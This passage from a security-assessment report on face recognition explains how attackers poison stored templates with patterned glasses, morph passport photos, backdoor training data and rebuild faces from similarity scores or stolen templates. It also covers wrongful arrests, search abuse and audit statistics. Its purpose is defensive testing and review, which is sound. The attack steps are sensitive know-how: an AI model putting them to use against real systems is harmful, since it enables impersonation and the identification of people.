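The attacker wears glasses with a pattern computed, as for impersonation, to bring his template closer to the victim's. He needs one photograph of her. The program that computes the pattern saves its intermediate designs. He first wears one that makes him just similar enough to the victim to be accepted, and the system stores the result as a new template of her. The system then accepts faces slightly more like his, so his next design can alter his template less. Eventually the system accepts him as the victim without the glasses.

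The number of poisoned templates an attacker needs depends on how the system compares faces. Imagine the victim's templates at 0 on a line and the attacker at 15, with a system that accepts anything within 10. If the system compares a new face with the nearest stored template, one poisoned template at 9 is enough, because the attacker is then only 6 away. If it compares the face with the average of all stored templates, and ten of those are genuine, the first poisoned template moves the average only from 0 to 0.8. The attacker then needs eight poisoned templates in total, each placed 9 beyond the current average, to bring the average within 10.

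The experiments follow the same pattern. They covered 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. An attack counted as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges cover three recognition models.

| Method of comparison | After 1 poisoned template | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored templates | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Nearest stored template | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
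| Learned boundary around the templates | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Giving recent templates more weight speeds up the attack, although it is a natural choice because faces change. With nearest-template comparison, one poisoned template then succeeded for 86% to 98% of pairs. The victim was rarely rejected more often than before, so she would have had no reason to complain.

These figures apply to an attacker who has the recognition model itself. When the attacker had to compute the glasses on a different model, the success rate after ten poisoned templates fell to between 5% and 30%, mostly because the system did not accept the designs in the first place. The tests also used glasses drawn on photographs, so real frames might work less well.

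### One photograph that matches two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport with a morph of their own face and a wanted man's, the clerk sees a fair likeness and issues a genuine passport that both can use.

A morph can match two people because a match requires only enough similarity. If the templates of two strangers have a cosine similarity of 0, a template exactly halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 (the cosine of 45°) to each. With a threshold of 0.40, it matches both. Real morphs are less exact, but the margin is wide. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading recognisers have made far fewer errors on ordinary photographs over the past seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little if at all.

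People are no better at detecting morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs improved the result by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces professionally did no better.

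Software can look for morphs in two ways. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph, looking for signs such as odd skin texture or blurred edges around the iris. A differential detector compares that photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of morphs, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, if they were trained on morphs made with the same morphing software. The detection rate can fall well below 40% for morphs made with unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software.

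At a workshop in May 2026, the NIST scientist Mei Ngan gave a similar figure of roughly 72% for one of the leading differential detectors, again at a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred. This is progress since July 2020, when Ngan, Grother and colleagues found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (2020) that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate.

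A 1% false alarm rate may still be too high for a busy office. If staff process 10,000 passport renewals a day and one contains a morph, such a detector has a 72% chance of catching it but also flags about 100 honest applicants. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, now ranks detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. That would cut the false alarms to 30 a day, but the detector would miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. An office therefore cannot assume it has no problem just because it has found no cases.

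Blended photographs are harder to detect in countries that accept paper photographs, because printing and scanning remove traces of the blending. In the 2020 tests, most detectors flagged most scanned photographs, genuine or not.

### Defences

*Data provenance.* A developer can record where each training image came from and who could alter it, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file. Checking the fingerprints later will reveal any file that has been replaced, but not whether the dataset was already corrupted when it arrived.

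Le Roux and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what a poisoned dataset can do. For template models, they advise using many identities and capping the number of photographs of each. In a dataset of a million photographs, a cap of 100 would limit each identity to 0.01% of the data, the share at which their attack failed. For liveness checks, they recommend existing backdoor defences from image classification, and for detectors, the precautions in earlier research on detectors.

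They also tested a defence that relies on a model learning a trigger faster than it learns a face. During training, it removes the ten identities that the model learns fastest in the early batches. This stopped the backdoor in all five template models, but it also removed about nine unpoisoned identities among thousands. Another defence is to run a second model from an independent source and investigate images on which the two disagree, which requires at least one model known to be clean.

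In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers by using five commercial AI models that interpret images to check for stickers, odd make-up and other suspicious features. If at least three models flagged an image, the method treated it as poisoned and adjusted its pixels until a face classifier trained only on clean images gave the correct name.

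The method detected and corrected every poisoned image. However, the two sets of face photographs contained only 27 poisoned images in total, and a detector that misses one in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. The vote also wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean images (5.6%) in one set and 1 of 83 (1.2%) in the other. The instructions to the AI models listed make-up and patches, the kinds of trigger used, among the things to look for. The models would probably not detect the nearly invisible changes of Iwamatsu and colleagues.

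A more basic limitation is that the correction step needs a classifier already known to be clean and the right name for each image. A developer cleaning a training set may have both, but when a stranger logs in, the right name is what the system has to determine. Operators would also have to consider whether they are allowed to send images of customers' faces to five outside companies.

*Supervised enrolment.* A trusted attendant can take the photograph to keep morphs from being enrolled, which Ngan and Grother consider one of the most effective defences. Where that is impractical, they suggest certified photographers or photo booths that send the picture directly to the issuing agency. An unattended booth needs its own liveness check, or an applicant can hold up a morph on a tablet. Supervision also makes a backdoor harder to use, since an attendant can tell an accomplice to take off patterned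 glasses or put away a sticky note, but it fails if the attendant is part of the fraud.

The simplest protection against template poisoning is to turn off automatic updating and ask people to enrol again every few years. A system can also refuse templates that drift too far from the original ones, but *Biometric Backdoors* points out that a new beard can cause the same drift. It proposes measuring the angle between successive updates instead, because poisoned updates all move the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine ones vary in direction.

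This check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned template. At the setting used, the system would discard about 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and 11% to 15% when the person was wearing glasses. That may be acceptable, because a discarded update does not lock anyone out. But the check needs two updates to compare, and when the system compares a face with the nearest stored template, the attacker often succeeds with one. The experiment also presented the poisoned templates one after another. If the victim uses her phone in between, the system would have to compare more than the last two updates.

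### If the reviewer cannot see the training data

Findings about backdoors would be largely guesswork, because outside reviewers cannot inspect training data, which is often confidential and may contain millions of private photographs. Vendors may raise this objection to any finding about training data, but it does not apply to the other two points of entry.

A reviewer can test enrolment entirely from outside the system. Testers morph the faces of pairs of consenting volunteers, using several tools, including new ones. They submit the morphs as an applicant would, both as files and as scanned prints, and record how many the system accepts and how often both volunteers then match. ISO/IEC 20059, published in 2025, offers a measure for this, based on how many of the volunteers' attempts match the morph and on how many recognition systems.

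Testers can also test template updating with two volunteers. The first enrols, and the testers confirm that the system rejects the second. They then present pictures that blend the two faces, gradually shifting from the first volunteer towards the second, and check after each accepted picture whether the second volunteer can get in. If the camera's liveness check blocks the pictures, the vendor can provide a test version without it. The testers should repeat the sequence with the first volunteer using the system normally between attempts.

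Outside tests can find signs of a backdoor but can hardly rule one out. Testers can give pairs of different people the same glasses, sticker or printed pattern and check whether their similarity scores rise sharply. A large rise is strong grounds for an investigation but does not prove sabotage, because covering part of the face also makes people look more alike to a recogniser. No rise means only that those objects are not triggers. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels, each black or white, has 2²²⁵ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Many would have similar effects, but no tester could cover more than a tiny fraction, so confidence about the rest has to come from the supplier's records.

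### What to ask for

From the supplier, the reviewer should request:

- a list of every trained model in the chain, including the face detector and liveness check, with its version and the origin of any ready-made model it builds on;
- the source of each training dataset, the people and companies able to change its images or labels, and file fingerprints from before training;
- the largest number of photographs of any one identity, and the results of any search for relabelled, duplicated or altered images;
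- reports of backdoor tests on each component and on the assembled chain, with the triggers tried and the share of poisoned data used;
- a signed record that links the tested model files to those the operator is running.

The operator should supply its rules for enrolment photographs and the share of photographs that applicants submit themselves. If it uses a morph detector, it should also supply the detection and false-alarm rates on morphs made with software absent from the detector's training data. If templates update automatically, the reviewer also needs to know when a new one is stored, how many are kept, how they are compared and how the originals can be restored. Access logs should show who added or replaced gallery images, and the reviewer can check a sample of those entries against the original applications.

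## How can the results and stored faces be misused?

Anyone who can see a result, run a search or copy the stored templates can misuse a face analysis system, even when every part of it works as designed. A detective can treat a lookalike as the culprit, a clerk can look up a neighbour, and a thief can reconstruct images of customers' faces from a copied database. These misuses don't require fooling the camera or corrupting the training data, so the tests described so far would miss them.

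A security review should cover misuse because the operator controls who can log in, what the screen shows and how long the server keeps the data. These are ordinary security settings, and a tester can check whether they work.

### A match treated as proof

A low false positive rate can mislead, because most of a system's matches can still be wrong. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) gives the example of police scanning a crowd of 10,000 people and getting ten watchlist matches, of which three are correct. The seven wrong matches give a false positive rate of 0.07%, but the precision, the share of matches that are correct, is only 30%. If officers stop all ten people, seven of those stops will be based on a wrong match.

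Precision depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, as well as on the software. Suppose those three were the only wanted people present. If 30 wanted people had walked past instead and the system had found them all, it would have produced 30 correct matches and about seven wrong ones, a precision of 81%. On a day when no wanted person walks past, every match is wrong. A vendor therefore cannot promise a precision in advance, so the operator has to measure it on site by recording what officers found after each match.

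Searching a gallery for the face in a crime-scene picture can also implicate innocent people. Many search tools return the most similar faces in the gallery, whether or not the culprit is there. If he isn't, every candidate is innocent, and a larger gallery only supplies closer lookalikes. A witness who then picks a candidate from a lineup adds little evidence, because the software selected that candidate for resembling the culprit.

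Both problems contributed to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. The ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented him, summarises the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In 2018 a shoplifter allegedly stole several watches from a Shinola shop. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned Williams's expired driving-licence photograph as a possible match.

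Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same video, so the lineup was just another comparison of Williams with the same poor footage. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, he left out information that would have alerted the magistrate that neither the match nor the lineup was reliable.

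In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He had been nowhere near the shop at the time of the theft. He sued in April 2021. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 without admitting liability, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also committed the police to new rules. Several of them address specific failures in the case:

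- Police may search for a face only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting case would no longer qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match before it becomes an investigative lead.
- A lead plus a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, and only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup.
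- The report on the lead must list anything that makes the picture less reliable, such as poor light, and the detective must attach it to any warrant request.

A written rule alone does not prevent over-reliance. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank, and prosecutors dropped the charges. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. According to the complaint, the police department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads.

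Other lawsuits make similar claims. A Tennessee grandmother who was detained for six months over bank thefts in North Dakota is seeking $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to the Detroit case) in April 2025 and held him for two days. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told reporters that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6.

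The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the US total at more than a dozen in recent years. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Trevis Williams, has seen seven in the last five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. These counts are not enough to calculate an error rate because nobody has published how many arrests followed a match. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty or never learned that police used the software.

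Required reviews can also be skipped. The New York Police Department (NYPD) requires a second person to check a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. A city watchdog found in November 2026 that about 8,700 searches by the department's Intelligence Division lacked the supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a second-hand account by a vendor of face comparison software. CaraComp calls this "about a third", but it attributes the total of 26,000 searches in 2025 to a different unit, so the true share is unclear. The figure also doesn't show how many of the unreviewed matches were wrong.

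Testers can measure over-reliance without putting anyone at risk of arrest. They photograph 50 volunteers who are not in the gallery and submit the pictures as ordinary search requests. Every candidate the software returns is wrong, so every lead the examiners issue is an error. Suppose the first examiner issues ten false leads. If a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answers rejects eight of them, but one who does rejects only three, the operator should hide the first examiner's answers from the second.

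The reviewer should also sample past matches and check what officers did next. Detroit agreed to do this for its cases from February 2017 to August 2023. Its auditors had to find every arrest or warrant that followed a lead, look for independent evidence, and notify the prosecutor where there was none.

An operator who wants more matches may lower the threshold, so ordinary users should not be able to change it. Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) describes a test of the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, false positives did not differ significantly by race, age or gender, but at lower thresholds performance differed between groups. The force had used 0.55 in ten trials between 2016 and 2019. The software may have changed since then, so the later test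 is only a rough guide to those trials. To test whether access to the threshold is restricted, the reviewer tries to change it from every type of user account and checks that the log records each attempt.

### Searches without a valid reason

A person with a valid login can search for an ex-partner, a journalist or a celebrity. The photograph does not show why someone wants the name, so the operator has to control searches in other ways.

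In recent US cases, police officers have been accused of misusing number-plate camera systems. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) reports that an officer allegedly used police cameras more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend. Putman's *5 Ga. officers fired, charged after alleged misuse of LPR system* (2026) reports that the police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers, who now face charges over using plate data for "non-law enforcement purposes". These cases did not involve faces, but face searches have the same weakness when nobody checks a trusted employee's reason for searching. A face search could be more intrusive because it can identify a stranger from a photograph and follow people who don't drive.

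*Surprise, surprise* (Dent, 2026) reports allegations of misuse outside police departments. Officers of US Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, allegedly abused databases that can draw on facial recognition and number-plate readers. The allegations concern the databases as a whole, so they don't show how many of the searches involved faces. Assessors still have reason to test the search tool that staff use as well as the recogniser behind it, because one query may reach several kinds of data.

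An organisation can also extend a system to new purposes without any employee acting secretly. The NYPD's policy limits face searches to the department's own photo collection unless one of three senior officials approves an exception. If the exception is a new kind of use, the department must add it to the published policy. In an August letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that the department had sometimes broken these limits. The city watchdog's November 2026 report, which includes the letter, found that the department largely complied with the city's surveillance law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief.

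CaraComp also reports that one NYPD unit made nearly 100 approved requests in 2025 for the border agency to search outside photo collections. People in those collections probably did not expect a city police force to search their photographs, so the reviewer should record the new purpose even though senior approval may make the search legitimate under the department's rules.

Private watchlists can cause similar harm. Suppose a shop manager adds a customer after an argument about a refund and enters "theft" as the reason. If other branches share the list, their guards will treat her as a thief, and the matching software will not reveal that the accusation is false. Police may then act on such a match. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno raises questions about officers' reliance on private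 security systems.

Four controls make these abuses harder, and a reviewer can test each of them.

The person who adds faces to a watchlist should not also approve them, and a guard who receives alerts doesn't need to search the whole gallery. The reviewer logs in as each type of user and tries every function, including exports and the programming interface, which may allow actions that the screen doesn't offer.

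*Recorded reasons.* If a system records the reason for a search in a free-text box, users can simply enter "investigation". A stronger system looks up the case number, confirms that the user works on that case and checks that the offence qualifies. Detroit's examiners must reject a request if it lacks the requester's name, rank or command, if it concerns a type of crime that doesn't qualify, or if police do not reasonably suspect the person shown of taking part.

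Each log entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, which makes tampering detectable. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the system should regularly send the newest fingerprint to someone outside the department. The reviewer deletes an entry from a copy of the log and checks whether the system detects the deletion.

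Watchlist entries should expire unless someone renews them with a reason. To test deletion, the reviewer enrols a volunteer, deletes her entry, and searches for her face both in the live system and after restoring a backup. The reviewer should also search any copies that other branches have already downloaded.

Search logs need to be kept longer than stored faces. Detroit must keep its search records for at least a year. Robert Williams sued fifteen months after his arrest, so if the police had kept records for only a year, they could have deleted the record of the search before his lawyers asked for it.

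### Decisions that an estimate does not support

An estimate can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a haulage company's drowsiness monitor detects 90% of drowsy drivers and gives a false alarm on 5% of shifts with an alert driver. These figures are invented, as are the others in this part. If drivers are drowsy on 20 of 1,000 shifts, the monitor flags 18 of those shifts and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alarms (27%) are correct.

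A 5% chance of a false alarm per shift is acceptable for a warning sound, which only briefly annoys the driver, but it does not justify docking his pay. A driver who stays alert through 20 shifts a month still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Punishing only drivers with two or more alarms lowers an alert driver's chance of being punished to 26%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which may be wrong, because a monitor that misreads one driver's eyelids or glasses is likely to misread them every day.

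Emotion estimates require a longer chain of inference, for example from an applicant's smile to her enthusiasm and then to how well she will do the job. Suppose smiling has a correlation of 0.5 with enthusiasm, and enthusiasm has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If smiling is related to performance only through enthusiasm, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so even a perfect smile detector would account for only about 2% of the variation in performance.

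The same problem can arise with age estimates. A shop can reasonably ask for ID when the software puts a customer under 25, because a wrong estimate only delays the customer by a minute. It should not report an 18-year-old for an underage purchase based on an estimate of 16, because estimates are often wrong by two years.

To test for unjustified inference, the reviewer lists every decision that uses the estimate and asks for evidence about each one. A vendor's figure for detecting closed eyes is weak evidence that the system can tell whether a driver is unfit for work. The reviewer should then check whether the system restricts the estimate to its approved use. If the company bought the monitor to wake drivers, a personnel manager's account should not have access to a driver's alarm history. Showing "eyes closed for two seconds" instead of "drowsy" also helps a supervisor see what the camera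 measured.

Testers can deliberately cause errors here too. For example, a rested volunteer in a parked lorry closes his eyes often enough to trigger several alarms, and the testers record what his supervisor does. If the supervisor starts disciplinary proceedings without asking about his sleep or watching the video, the company's safeguard of a second reviewer has failed. The testers should agree with management in advance to stop the exercise at that point and explain it to the supervisor.

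### Rebuilding a face from scores

A system that reports how similar two faces are reveals information about the stored template. Kim and colleagues' attack, which needs only 100 scores per person, treats each score as an equation. If xᵢ is the template of a face the attacker submits and y is the victim's template, the score is sᵢ = xᵢ · y, which multiplies the two lists of numbers term by term and adds the products. The attacker knows xᵢ and sᵢ and wants to find y.

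In a simplified example, each template has three numbers instead of the usual several hundred, and a length of 1. The victim's template is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The attacker submits two faces whose templates are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the service returns 0.48 and 0.60, which are the first two numbers of the victim's template. Although the attacker knows nothing about the third number, the attacker's best guess, (0.48, 0.60, 0), has a similarity of 0.77 to the real template (the square root of 0.48² + 0.60²), which would exceed many thresholds.

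An outsider doesn't know how the service computes its templates, so he substitutes a public model that arranges faces in a similar way. Kim and colleagues chose 100 faces that capture the main ways faces differ, and corrected for differences between their model and the service's. They then trained a network to turn the estimated template into a picture.

On three standard photo sets, Amazon Rekognition accepted 93% to 97% of the rebuilt faces at a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. At that threshold, the attack began to work well after about 50 scores. Against three open-source recognisers, the attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time at thresholds that allow one false match in a million.

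The rebuilt faces did not look much like the victims to a human eye, so a clerk comparing the two pictures might stop the attack. In an automatic login, no person compares them. Kim and colleagues sent image files straight to the service, but a fraudster facing a liveness check would also have to print, display or inject the picture.

The simplest defence is to return only "match" or "no match". Nearly all of the attacker's 100 faces would produce "no match", which reveals very little about the template. The reviewer should inspect the data the app receives as well as its screen, because a score hidden from the screen can remain in the network traffic or an error log. Kim and colleagues point out that hiding scores does not stop developers and other insiders who can read the service's raw responses.

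Query limits also help if they cap the scores requested about each enrolled person, not just the requests from each user. Otherwise, ten accounts that each request ten scores about the same customer can together collect the full hundred. A daily limit is also weak, because an attacker can combine scores collected over months as long as the stored template stays the same. Testers can check the limit by using several accounts to request scores about one volunteer over several days.

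A third possibility is to change the recogniser. The attack succeeded 0.13% of the time against one model trained to arrange faces differently from the public models, but 41% of the time against another design. In both tests the attackers kept their original public model, so someone who obtained a model closer to the new one might do better.

### Rebuilding or finding a face from a stolen template

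A thief who copies the database has whole templates and doesn't need scores. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) rebuilt realistic faces from such templates with an existing image generator. The generator works only with templates made by its own recogniser, so they ran public photographs through both that recogniser and the target system's, then trained a small network to convert the target's templates into ones the generator could use. Once the network was trained, rebuilding a face took under three seconds.

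Four other recognisers accepted an average of 84% of the pictures made from one ordinary recognition model's templates, and 77% of those made from another's. A stolen template can therefore help a thief get into systems unrelated to the one it was stolen from. The test thresholds allowed 1% false matches, which is lenient. A bank with a stricter setting would probably accept fewer of the pictures.

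Splitting each template between servers gives only limited protection, because an attacker can rebuild a face from part of a template. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites earlier work that did this accurately. When Han and colleagues used less than 30% of the numbers in each template, one recogniser still accepted about a third of the rebuilt faces.

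A thief may be able to identify people from stolen templates without reconstructing their faces. Suppose someone steals a clinic's patient templates, which are stored without names. The thief runs the same recognition model on a million photographs from social media and compares the resulting templates with the stolen ones. At a false match rate of one in a million, each patient's template will match about one stranger on average, plus the patient if her picture is there, which is few enough to check by hand.

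Operators cannot protect face templates the way they protect passwords. A website stores a scrambled version of a password, which works because the same password always scrambles to the same result. Two photographs of one person produce slightly different templates, and ordinary scrambling would turn them into completely different results that could not be compared. Template protection therefore needs a transformation that hides the original numbers but keeps similar faces comparable.

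ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, sets three main requirements for such a transformation. Nobody should be able to recover the face from the protected template, or to tell that protected templates in two databases belong to the same person. The customer cannot change her face, so the operator should also be able to cancel a leaked template and create a different one from the same face.

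Han and colleagues tested three protection methods on templates from a recogniser that already disguises the input photograph. The table shows the share of rebuilt faces that the four other recognisers accepted.

| Template protection | Lowest of four recognisers | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 98% | 83% |
| MLP-Hash | 55% | 82% | 66% |
| SlerpFace | 8% | 79% | 28% |
| PolyProtect | 6% | 50% | 20% |

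Disguising the photograph did not protect the template, since the attack succeeded 83% of the time when no other protection was used. PolyProtect and SlerpFace reduced the attack's success rate greatly against three of the recognisers, but much less against the fourth, a small model designed for phones.

MLP-Hash may do better in practice than in this test. It normally scrambles each person's template with a different secret, but Han and colleagues used one secret for everybody, so the translation network had to learn only one scrambling. An operator who uses one secret for everybody also weakens the method. The reviewer should ask how the system creates the secrets, where it stores them, and whether a thief who copies the templates would get the secrets too.

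Another option is encryption that lets a computer compare templates without decrypting them. Han and colleagues consider it computationally demanding, and whoever holds the key can still recover the templates.

To test the protection, volunteers enrol and an independent team receives a copy of their protected templates. The team tries to rebuild the faces with current tools and counts how many of the rebuilt faces the operator's system and several others accept. It also enrols each volunteer in two databases and tries to match the records between them. The operator then cancels one volunteer's template and issues a new one, and the testers check that the old one no longer works.

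### Planting forbidden searches

The most direct way to test whether an operator would stop misuse is to attempt misuse. The head of the organisation and its lawyers approve the test in advance, but the people who normally review searches don't know when it will happen. Volunteers agree to let testers enrol and search for their faces, so nobody's privacy suffers. Employees then use their ordinary accounts to submit a mix of forbidden and legitimate requests.

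For each request, the testers record whether the system blocked it, someone noticed it within a fixed period, such as 30 days, or it went unnoticed. The results below are invented.

| Planted request | Sent | Blocked at once | Noticed within 30 days | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a case number | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for an offence that doesn't qualify | 20 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Watchlist entry without grounds | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
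| Real case number, unrelated person's photograph | 20 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The operator missed a quarter of the requests overall, but 70% of those that used a real case number. A dishonest employee would choose that method, because the form is complete and only someone who opens the case file can see that the photograph doesn't belong there. The perfect result in the top row comes from only 20 attempts, so the true miss rate there could still be as high as about 14%.

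The testers also measure how often the system refused or delayed legitimate requests, which is equivalent to a false-alarm rate. They should look up every planted request in the log. A search that left no entry is worse than one that reviewers overlooked, because no later investigation could find it.

The results also help the operator decide how many searches to audit. If auditors check a random 2% of searches, they have a 2% chance of selecting any single forbidden search. An employee would have to make about 149 forbidden searches for the auditors to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one. More than 2,000 searches, as in the Kentucky allegation, would put about 40 in the sample. Random checks are therefore good at catching habitual misuse but would usually miss a single search for an ex-partner. An automatic alert when one user repeatedly searches for the same person would catch habitual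 misuse sooner, and testers can check the alert by planting repeated searches.

Testers can run similar tests at a bank or a shop. They can ask an employee to try to open the face template of a customer she isn't serving, export a thousand records, or add a volunteer to the shop's watchlist after an invented quarrel. They should then remove every planted entry and confirm that no other branch kept a copy.

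### Is misuse a matter for policy?

Some security specialists may object that misuse is a matter for managers, courts and legislators. On this view, a tester can measure whether a mask fools a camera but has no special knowledge of whether police should search for shoplifters' faces. They may add that if a security score included such questions, assessors with different politics would score the same system differently.

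The objection applies to deciding what the rules should be, but a tester can take the operator's written rules and the law as given and measure whether the system enforces them. A tester can check whether a guard's account can export the watchlist, just as they can check whether a silicone mask passes the liveness check. Detroit's police directive treats misuse and security together, placing its rules on access, passwords and search logs under the heading "Security and Maintenance".

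The cases also suggest that policy alone is not enough to prevent misuse. Osorio's complaint says that the police department already had the right rule. The NYPD required a supervisor's approval, but thousands of searches apparently went ahead without it. In both places the weakness was in enforcement, and a test could have revealed it.

An operator that forbids nothing would pass every test of its own rules. The reviewer should therefore report the rules alongside the results and test some basic controls, including named accounts, complete logs and working deletion, regardless of what the rules permit. Judging the rules requires a different kind of assessment, such as Radiya-Dixit's audit, which scores police deployments against legal and ethical standards.

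Technical controls also cannot stop every misuse of a result. An officer can photograph the screen with a private phone, or tell a witness which man the system matched. The reviewer can interview staff and examine past cases for signs of such misuse, but should record it as a risk that the planted searches did not test.

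## How much does a passed test prove?

A passed test proves that one version of a product, at one setting, stopped all or nearly all of the attacks that a laboratory tried. It cannot prove that those attacks never succeed, and it is no evidence about attacks the laboratory left out. A bank that buys the product may run a later version, on hundreds of phone models, in whatever light its customers have at home.

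### No successes in 150 attempts

iBeta (2025) issued a letter in October about face software from Identy, whose active system missed no attacks in the Rally. Testers presented five types of artefact 150 times each on a Samsung Galaxy S20, and did the same on an iPhone 15. The software accepted none of the 1,500 presentations as live.

Let p be the true chance that one attack of a given type succeeds. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

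(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 150 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2% at 95% confidence.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 35 independent tries has about an even chance of getting in (1 − 0.98³⁵ = 51%). The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) therefore limits remote identity checks to five tries, which lowers the chance to about 10%. But laboratories normally turn this limit off during the test, so a pass does not show that the limit works.

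The relevant figure is the success rate for each attack type. A vendor might prefer to pool all 1,500 presentations and claim a rate below 0.2%, but here too pooling can hide a type that the system handles poorly.

Even the 2% limit holds only if the tries are independent, which is rarely true. FIDO's 150 tries per type come from 15 people, with one artefact of each person and ten tries per artefact. If a mask has the wrong sheen, it will probably fail all ten times. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of tries, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tries, m is the number per artefact, and ρ measures how alike the results for one artefact are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 150 tries count as about 27 independent tries, and the upper limit rises from 2% to about 10%. If ρ is 1, they count as 15, and the limit is 18%. A test with no successes can't be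 used to estimate ρ, because every artefact gave the same result.

A product can pass even if some attacks succeed. FIDO's face verification programme allows up to 10 successful attacks in 150 attempts for each artefact type, and 84 in 2,100 across all 14 types. If one type succeeds at the 10-in-150 rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts with it has a 29% chance of getting through at least once. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* gives limits of 0% at Level 1, 1% at Level 2 and 5% at Level 3, so the zero that Paravision attributes to iBeta applies only to Level 1.

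### Stored images, volunteers and real customers

Biometric testers distinguish three kinds of test. A technology test runs software on a fixed collection of images, as NIST did in 2023. It is cheap, and testers can repeat it exactly, but it leaves out user behavior such as holding a phone at a bad angle or giving up halfway. A scenario test has volunteers use the product in conditions that imitate its intended use. An operational test studies the deployed system with its real users.

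Operational tests are the most realistic but the weakest at counting missed attacks, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary login. FaceTec (2025) cites more than 3.5 billion real-world checks a year alongside its laboratory results, but nobody can calculate a missed-attack rate from those checks without knowing how many were attacks. Testers therefore have to stage their own attacks, just as they plant searches to test for misuse.

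Results can change a great deal from one kind of test to another. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured part of that change for nine commercial liveness checks in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*.

### Nine liveness checks, three phones and bad light

The study took place in September 2024 with 634 paid volunteers. The nine products came from different vendors, and all but one were already in use. All nine were passive, and their vendors claimed they could detect highly sophisticated attacks. Before the test, each vendor set its software to reject about 1% of genuine users.

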